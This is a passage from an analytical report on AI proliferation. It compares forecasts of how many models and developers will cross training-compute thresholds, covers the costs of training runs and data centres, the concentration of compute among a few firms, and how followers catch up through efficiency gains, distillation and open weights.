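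The moving count therefore stays flat mostly because of the assumptions. Kumar and Manning drew the largest run's share from the same range every year, so they were very unlikely to find a trend in the number of models near the frontier. Their forecast is useful for estimating how quickly models will accumulate above a fixed threshold, but it is little help in predicting whether the group at the top will grow.

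They tested the method on 2020–2023, and all the true counts fell within its 90% intervals. This is limited support, because they had used data from the same years to build the method and some intervals were very wide. For 2021, the interval for the number of models near the frontier was 5 to 34, with a median of 9, and the true number was 19. The forecast is also sensitive to its inputs. When they are varied one at a time, the 2028 median for 10^25 FLOP ranges from 137 to 359, though for 10^26 it ranges only from 64 to 113. The highest figures come from assuming that smaller models get more of the compute, which may be realistic because Epoch's database leaves many of them out.

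### Epoch's three scenarios

A month later, Epoch AI, which maintains the database, published its own forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It first estimates the size of the largest training run from the developer's spending on hardware for it, the computing each dollar of hardware buys, and the length of the run. Its other three inputs are the number of notable models per year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of models across sizes. It adjusts that spread to fit the number chosen for models above the one-tenth threshold, then draws the year's models from the adjusted spread.

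Epoch varied the three inputs that it considered most important and easiest to interpret, which gave three scenarios for 2030.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier per year | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

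The median scenario continues past trends, so the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, but disappointing progress stops them from building larger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers get funding.

Even in the conservative scenario, 61 models pass 10^26 FLOP, though only three a year are near the frontier. A regulator counting models above that fixed threshold would see rapid growth in a field that one or two companies dominate. Epoch's sensitivity tests support this, because the assumed number of models near the frontier strongly affects the count above 10^26 FLOP in the first few years but has little effect by 2030, when a model of that size will be average.

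The aggressive scenario is better read as an upper limit than a likely outcome. Training all its models would take about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while most projections of total AI power, including serving customers, are around 100 gigawatts. Epoch calls the scenario plausible but unlikely, even after halving its investment because an earlier version needed still more power. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts.

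Epoch's historical test was stricter than Kumar and Manning's. It used only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models above four thresholds in 2024, and its predictions were off by five models on average. When the test started from 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models.

The two forecasts agree fairly well on the number of models above a fixed compute threshold, at least at first. Epoch expected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later, while Kumar and Manning expected 7 and 24. But the forecasts differ by a factor of two on the number near the frontier. Epoch's figure of 11 models in 2030, with growth of 11% a year, implies six or seven in 2025, compared with Kumar and Manning's 14. Part of the gap may come from how models are counted. Epoch counts a base model and everything its developer makes from it by post-training as one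 model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one.

### From models to organisations

Both forecasts count models, and a developer can train several in a year. Epoch listed forecasting the number of developers as future work. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the number of models by the number each developer trains. If each developer near the frontier trains two a year, Kumar and Manning's 15 models would come from seven or eight developers, and Epoch's median of 11 models in 2030 would come from five or six.

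Two models per developer is an assumption, and Epoch's table supports higher and lower figures. Its six models within a factor of ten of Grok-3 came from five developers, or 1.2 each, which would mean 12 or 13 developers for 15 models. The whole table averages 2.75 models per developer, which would mean five or six developers. However, the table covers more than two years, and its counts range from one model each for four developers to eight for OpenAI. The number of models can rise without more developers if the same few companies release more often. In its conservative scenario, Epoch assumed that one or two developers would produce the three models near the frontier.

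The largest run's share of the year's training compute gives a separate check, because it limits how many developers can train at that scale. If the largest run takes 50%, at most two developers can. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about 37% of the known total in 2023, so that total could have covered at most two runs of its size, including Gemini itself. The largest model of 2022 used 15%, which put the limit at six. In Epoch's median scenario for the future, all training runs together use about five times the compute of the largest, so at most five developers could train at that scale.

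The ceiling limits only how many organisations can match the largest run. If that run uses 50% of the compute, the other half could still supply ten runs a tenth as large, all of which would count as near the frontier. The actual number of organisations matching the largest run is likely to be below the ceiling, since much of the remaining compute goes to smaller models or to second models from the same developer. The historical shares leave out unannounced models, so they overstate the largest run's share.

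Kumar and Manning favoured low shares in their forecast because they expected more developers, citing the arrival of xAI, Inflection and Mistral, so using those shares as evidence of proliferation would be circular. By mid-2025, xAI had carried out the largest training run, and neither Inflection nor Mistral had come within a factor of ten of it.

On the central assumptions, between five and eight developers would train near the frontier towards 2030, compared with about five in mid-2025. The scenarios range from one or two to nearly thirty. The premise that more organisations will pay for larger training runs is well supported if "larger" means above any fixed size, even one far above GPT-3's. But neither forecast gives a strong reason to expect many more developers to train at the largest scale of the day, and in the conservative scenario the number falls.

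### The forecasts against the record in late 2026

Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 models at the 10^25 FLOP scale by the end of 2024, close to Epoch's count of 24. They expected 45 by the end of 2025, and Epoch had already found 33 by the middle of that year.

There is too little data to judge Kumar and Manning's forecast at 10^26 FLOP. The table lists two models, and xAI's Grok 4 is a third, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It was still the largest known training run in a September 2026 summary by Epoch AI. Three known models is at the very bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. Their median for the end of 2026 is 24 and their lower bound is 12, but the known total can't confirm or refute that because compute figures are missing for most models released since the end of 2025.

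The largest known training run is also smaller than the trend would predict. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. At that rate, the sixteen months after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 would have led to a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than eight times as large as Grok 4's.

A real pause could explain some of this. Transformer reported that the richest companies had run short of chips, and that the shift to reinforcement learning had made larger runs less urgent. But developers have also become more secretive, and the AI Index lists falling disclosure among the field's problems. Epoch used to estimate undisclosed compute from benchmark scores. That method doesn't work for reasoning models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the extra compute they use while answering also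 raises their scores. So outside estimates became much harder at about the time most leading developers adopted the new methods.

The forecasts' inputs are easier to check than their results. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or 4.1 times a year. This matches Kumar and Manning's central assumption, though it covers only one company. Their assumption that 40% of compute goes to the final training of released models looks too high. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers. If experiments still took most of the R&D half, as in 2024, final training got less than a quarter of the total. But with compute growing fourfold a year, lowering the share from 40% to 25% delays the fixed counts by only about four months.

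Epoch's conservative scenario, which allowed $30 billion of hardware for the largest training run in 2030, already looks too cautious given current spending. The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of about $35 billion, although that figure may include buildings and power equipment as well as chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Running all of it for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed would provide roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. SpaceXAI may not devote all of it to one training run, since it now rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

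## What it costs to stay at the frontier and who can pay

Figures for the cost of frontier AI range from $150 million to nearly $900 billion, largely because they measure different things. A final training run takes a few months of chip time, but someone also has to buy the cluster of chips it runs on, which costs far more. The developer's yearly compute bill covers final training runs, experiments and serving customers. Many organisations could pay for one large run but couldn't pay that bill every year, so the yearly bill is the best guide to who can stay at the frontier.

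### The training run, the cluster and the yearly bill

Developers rarely publish the cost of a final training run. SiliconANGLE (2026) put GPT-4's at about $150 million, and put the cost of running the model for users at $2.3 billion within two years. Cottier and colleagues projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

A rough calculation suggests that this forecast was reasonable. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 40,000 H100 chips a year at 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power OpenAI used grew that year from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents. If the average was one million, each cost about $16,000 for the year.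 At that price, a run of Grok 4's size would cost about $640 million, and one 1.6 times as large would cost more than $1 billion.

The trend since 2020 implies a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, which would cost $5 billion at the same price. Chips get cheaper each year, so the actual cost would be somewhat lower. These figures are estimates rather than disclosed costs, so they make the forecast plausible but don't confirm it.

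Building the cluster costs much more than a single run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. With the purchase spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, so a 100-day run using the whole site would cost about $2.3 billion. The yearly total rises to $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

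Developers can rent clusters instead of buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their yearly compute bills therefore include the cost of building the clusters.

Anthropic disclosed its costs in October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering. The breakdown below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the last two rows are estimates.

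| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to its models, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Two thirds of the 2026 bill went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A final training run costing $1 billion would have been only about a sixth of that share. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

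Anthropic's spending commitments total $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Some of the contracts run into the 2030s, and Anthropic can cancel some of them early.

### Why these costs favour a few large developers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argued that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market for large models. Economies of scale arise because a developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the result. If those fixed costs are F, each unit of use costs c to serve, and customers buy q units, then

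average cost = F/q + c

The cost of research per customer falls as sales grow, so a developer with ten times as many customers as a rival pays a tenth as much per customer for the same research.

In the first half of 2026, according to its accounts, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after the cost of serving customers. That easily covered the $5.93 billion it spent on computing for training, research and internal use. A rival with a tenth of the sales and the same margin would have had about $1.4 billion left. If it had matched Anthropic's spending on that computing, it would have lost about $4.5 billion in six months, before paying any staff.

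Economies of scope arise when one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. Developers can adapt one large model to many tasks and sell it as a chatbot, a programming tool and an API. The hardware can serve several purposes too. By outside estimates, Meta split its chips about evenly in mid-2025 between frontier AI and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements users see. If Meta's frontier models earn little, it still has another use for the chips.

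Korinek and Vipra worried that the market might tip, meaning one company's lead would keep growing until its rivals could no longer compete. A company with more revenue can buy more compute and train better models, which bring in more revenue. They also worried about vertical integration, where one company works at several stages of production. Google now sells chips and cloud services to Anthropic while competing with it.

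They also found strong forces in the other direction. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. A year later, 14 companies had produced models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare answers. The top two models were so close that users would be expected to prefer the leader's answer only about 52% of the time. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in under 18 months, and some of its rivals' models were open-weight.

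Korinek and Vipra likened this to Bertrand competition, in which companies selling nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Customers benefit, but the companies have nothing left to pay for research. Fierce price competition can therefore leave the market to a few companies, because only those with other income can keep paying the fixed costs.

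By 2026 the leaders had moved away from that extreme. Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Price cuts and discounts still reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

The market has become concentrated in a few companies. At the end of 2023, 69% of spending on generative AI went to OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, with revenue reportedly running at $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, against more than $40 billion for OpenAI. The real gap is smaller, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. At last count, every other dedicated model developer had revenue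 below $1 billion a year. This excludes Google and Meta, which have other businesses.

### Entrants and exits

xAI is the strongest example of successful entry. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third on the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

New start-ups have raised large sums since then, but most of these sums are small compared with what the leading developers spend. AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in its first round in March 2026. That would cover about nine days of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, or one training run the size of Grok 4's with less than $400 million left over. AMI Labs may never want such a run, because LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. An investor's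 list of billion-dollar start-ups is therefore a poor guide to how many developers will train at the frontier.

National models are affordable because they use relatively little compute, which is also why they are usually far from the frontier. At the 2025 price calculated above, 10^25 FLOP costs about $13 million in chip time, and Saudi Aramco's Metabrain took only slightly more compute than that. Many governments could pay for a run of that size, but matching a one-gigawatt data centre would require $38 billion upfront.

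China has far more developers and hardware than most countries, but its companies have less money and weaker clusters than the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The Huawei site's capacity is still equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, it would provide about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, not far short of the compute used to train Grok 4. The owner of such a site would have enough hardware to train near the known frontier, though doing so would leave much less for experiments and customers.

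Some entrants have given up their independence or lost much of their staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its employees, and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. These deals had much the same effect as formal takeovers, which drew the attention of competition authorities.

xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The contract later grew, and according to Anthropic's prospectus, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, expected in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill at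 its third-quarter rate.

The deal makes sense because Anthropic could earn more from the chips than SpaceXAI could. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and could not meet all its customers' demand. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was earning less than $1 billion a year from all its products. For a company in that position, part of the cost of training its own models is the rent it could have charged a rival. SpaceXAI is still competing, since it was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time.

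The same rental market can help new developers, who no longer need to build a data centre before they start, but only while they can outbid companies such as Anthropic, which probably earn much more revenue per chip.

### How much of the world's compute is left

Epoch estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and other kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems and image generators.

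These shares are uncertain partly because nobody knows how many chips were waiting for installation. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. Epoch's more detailed estimates from September 2026 add up to 6.1 million for the five developers, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller one. Their combined share was therefore probably less than half.

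Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A new developer that does not build its own data centres will probably have to rent from one of them.

The leaders have so far been able to grow faster than world supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch illustrates how soon this could end with two companies that hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They grow a third faster than the total, so their share after t years is

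20% × (4/3)^t

This gives about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Once the companies have most of the world's compute, their supply can grow only about as fast as the total.

Epoch calls the illustration naive, but its assumptions are close to recent growth rates. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the world total roughly tripled in 2025. The limit could come sooner based on more recent figures from Epoch AI, in which additions to world capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total also grew at that rate while the two companies continued to quadruple, they would pass 80% in just under three years.

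### Borrowed money, chips and power

Lenders have been more willing to finance this growth than Anthropic's past revenue would suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year.

About $34.5 billion of the debt is for buying Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Anthropic agreed to lease the equipment for five years. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and uses Anthropic's lease payments to repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has promised to cover part of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that part pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. (The supported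 lenders are also repaid first, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference.)

The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, the company renting the sites for Anthropic, fails to pay.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. This is well supported for Anthropic and probably for OpenAI, since lenders want to put much more money into such deals. It is less well supported for new entrants, because Anthropic's deals depended on its promise of long-term payments and on large suppliers willing to share the risk because they profit from selling more chips. A start-up without customers has much less to offer lenders and suppliers.

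Chips and working data centres are in short supply. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but when demand outran its supply in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*). That purchase was the main reason it returned to an operating loss after its first profitable quarter. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% earlier in the year. A smaller developer that has to rent at short notice pays these higher prices without Anthropic's revenue.

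Power is hard to buy quickly because a usable site needs land, permits and a large grid connection. Anthropic and Fluidstack used five sites with several developers, which let them build in parallel. Together the sites will supply 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment, less than the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025.

### Who can pay if spending grows quickly or slowly

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably afford continued rapid growth in spending as long as their revenue keeps up. You and Bye estimate that the two companies' combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, 3.5 times its level at the start of the year. If it tripled each year from there, it would reach about $315 billion in August 2027 and nearly $950 billion a year later. Growth at that rate would cover even Anthropic's commitments.

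Google and Meta can draw on income from their older businesses and already own large numbers of chips. But even the richest companies are starting to need outside money. Epoch expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI building programme. SpaceXAI has a large cluster and earns rental income, but to keep up it would have to rent out much less of the cluster. A sixth company would need comparable sales or a very rich parent. Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious candidates, though Epoch does not know how much compute their own model developers use.

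Fast growth would eventually run into the limits of chip production. Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, continuing to quadruple it would require total investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, around 8% of current world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the largest training runs would have to grow more slowly, however much the leaders were willing to pay.

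If revenue growth slows first, Anthropic is more exposed than Google or Meta. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. If revenue kept growing at 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $195 billion over the following year. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, it would take in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion of commitments due within 12 months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive that year.

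The following years would be harder to pay for. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, about one and a half times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contract with 90 days' notice from early 2027, but its contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom are much harder to end. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* says Anthropic can meet all its commitments only if its annual revenue grows to hundreds of billions of dollars.

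Slow growth could still leave more developers near the frontier, because they would have less to catch up with. A run with a tenth of the largest run's compute would cost about $64 million in chip time at 2025 prices if the largest run stayed at Grok 4's size, and about $500 million if it grew to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. AMI Labs could pay for several runs at $64 million each, and so could many governments, although they would also need money for the experiments that come before a successful run. Companies with too much computing capacity might also rent it out more cheaply. But disappointing revenue would make investors less willing to fund newcomers. Under fast growth, the frontier would probably be limited to the present five developers or fewer.

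## How later developers catch up at lower cost

Proliferation can also mean growth in the number of organisations that have a given capability, which continues after the leaders have moved on to better models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in August 2025. By late April 2026, according to data from Epoch AI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba had all released models that scored at least as high. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) was less than a tenth of a point short. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the count of six developers, including OpenAI, is approximate. Moonshot also published its model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run a model roughly as capable as GPT-5.

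### Two effects of falling costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this spread with a simple model. The performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the amount of computation that i dollars buy at current chip prices, and f_a is the performance that this computation produces with current training methods. Both improve over time. The cost of training a program to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

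More efficient training has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more organisations can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, which helps the leaders too. Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual each spend a constant amount on training. The large company reaches a new capability first, then the smaller company, and then the individual, by which time the large company has a much better model.

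The example assumes that nobody raises their spending and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the leaders have raised spending faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens their lead. But the lead shrinks if a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves accuracy very little.

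The access effect matters more for harm when a fixed level of capability is enough to do damage and a better model does little to prevent it. This may be the case in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Some biological models also need little computation to begin with. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, which dates from the same period.

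The performance effect matters more when the danger comes from abilities that nobody has seen before. These abilities will usually appear first in the leaders' models, so a government would need to oversee only a few companies.

In cybersecurity, a leader can use its better model to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but the repairs must also reach users quickly, because a published fix can be turned into an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

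### How fast the cost falls

Estimates of how fast training methods improve range from about 3 times to 60 times a year. An improvement of g times a year means that reaching the same performance takes 1/g as much compute as it did a year earlier. If chip prices stay the same, then

cost after t years = original cost ÷ g^t

A capability that costs $100 million to train therefore costs $1 million after ln 100 ÷ ln g years.

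| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the cost to fall from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years |

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar numbers from others, including a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Six is a reasonable middle value, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain at several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

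The highest estimate, 16 to 60 times per year for models from 2023 to 2025, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

The estimates differ partly because the study behind the figure of 3 uses data from before reasoning models appeared and leaves out most of the gains from post-training, which the MIRI post includes. The MIRI post also fits its trend to the models that used compute most efficiently at each date. That makes the trend a better guide to how little compute a newcomer would need to reach an old level of performance than to how fast a typical developer improves.

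The higher range probably overstates the real saving. Later developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, so some of the cost has moved from training to use. The lower estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

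Cheaper chips shorten these times. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy grew about 1.4-fold a year, doubling about every two years. If that continued, the wait would fall from 4.2 to 3.2 years at the slowest rate in the table, and from 2.6 to 2.2 years at 6 times a year. Developers that rent their chips may miss this benefit when rental prices rise. The calculation also leaves out the cost of experiments.

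### How methods and abilities spread

Followers have much less compute than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). To narrow that gap, a follower needs sources of efficiency that help it more than they help the leaders.

Published methods help leaders as well as followers, but knowing that something works can save a follower a long search. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although DeepMind had published only an outline of its design. Their version scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. Several developers likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

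Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Some have moved from leading developers to smaller ones, such as from OpenAI to the French start-up Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction. The leaders can also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

A follower can also collect a stronger model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice often called distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute keep up, because it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Epoch suggests, from patchy evidence, that distillation could cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation also needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's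 reasoning ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens.

Distillation works less well as the follower's model gets smaller. R1 scored 80% on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Followers probably still need their own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills. A leader can also block distillation by keeping its strongest model to itself.

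By a rough calculation, distillation could halve the time by which followers lag leaders. Suppose that both increase their training compute fivefold a year, the trend since 2020, and that better methods triple what they get from each unit of compute every year. Together these are equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in compute. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would then be about ten months behind (ln 10 ÷ ln 15 years). If distillation reduced the disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the lag would be about five months.

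Open weights let an organisation skip the initial training and pay only to adapt and run the model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less. How much capability spreads this way depends on what a few developers publish. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and by April 2026 Meta was backing away from its commitment to open weights.

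### What DeepSeek's cost figure covered

DeepSeek became the best-known example of catching up cheaply when it released R1 in January 2025 and share prices fell. Many people took R1's training cost to be about $5.6 million, a figure from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

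The figure covers the final training of V3, and about 96% of the chip time went to pre-training. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. It prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour, so it leaves out the up-front cost of buying a cluster.

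The research omitted from the $5.6 million figure probably cost more than the training run it covers. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If DeepSeek did the same, developing V3 cost well over twice the published figure. Comparing that figure with a leading developer's yearly compute bill or the price of its data centre is therefore misleading.

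The figure is believable as the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the reported chip time, each chip would have run at about a third of an H100's peak speed, which is normal. At the price OpenAI paid for compute in 2025, the same run would have cost about $4 million. So DeepSeek kept the cost low by using fewer operations, not by paying unusually little for each one.

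GPT-4, released 21 months before DeepSeek's December 2024 model, took more than six times as much compute to train and scored seven points lower on Epoch's index. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance threefold each year, a developer in December 2024 could have matched GPT-4 with about a seventh of its compute. DeepSeek used slightly more than that and got a better model. This progress was faster than the lowest estimate implies, but it was not a sharp break from the trend.

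The comparison between R1 and o1 is less certain because OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1.

DeepSeek's release also encouraged other developers. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), some Chinese companies started building foundation models (large general-purpose models) only after DeepSeek. Many roughly matched the best open-weight models in about six months. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

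### How far behind the followers are

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can pass with a slightly lower score. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the index's usual rate.

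Benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 tests. The lag was 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train, deliberately or not, on material similar to the public questions. The team suspected that the gap on real work was wider still, but called this speculation. Epoch's comparison also omits models that the leaders have not released.

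However, private tests may exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores. Nobody has measured the size of these effects. The evidence supports a general lag of between four and ten months, though four is probably too short. Even ten months is much shorter than the 2.6 to 4.2 years in the cost example, because these followers have perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute rather than a hundredth.

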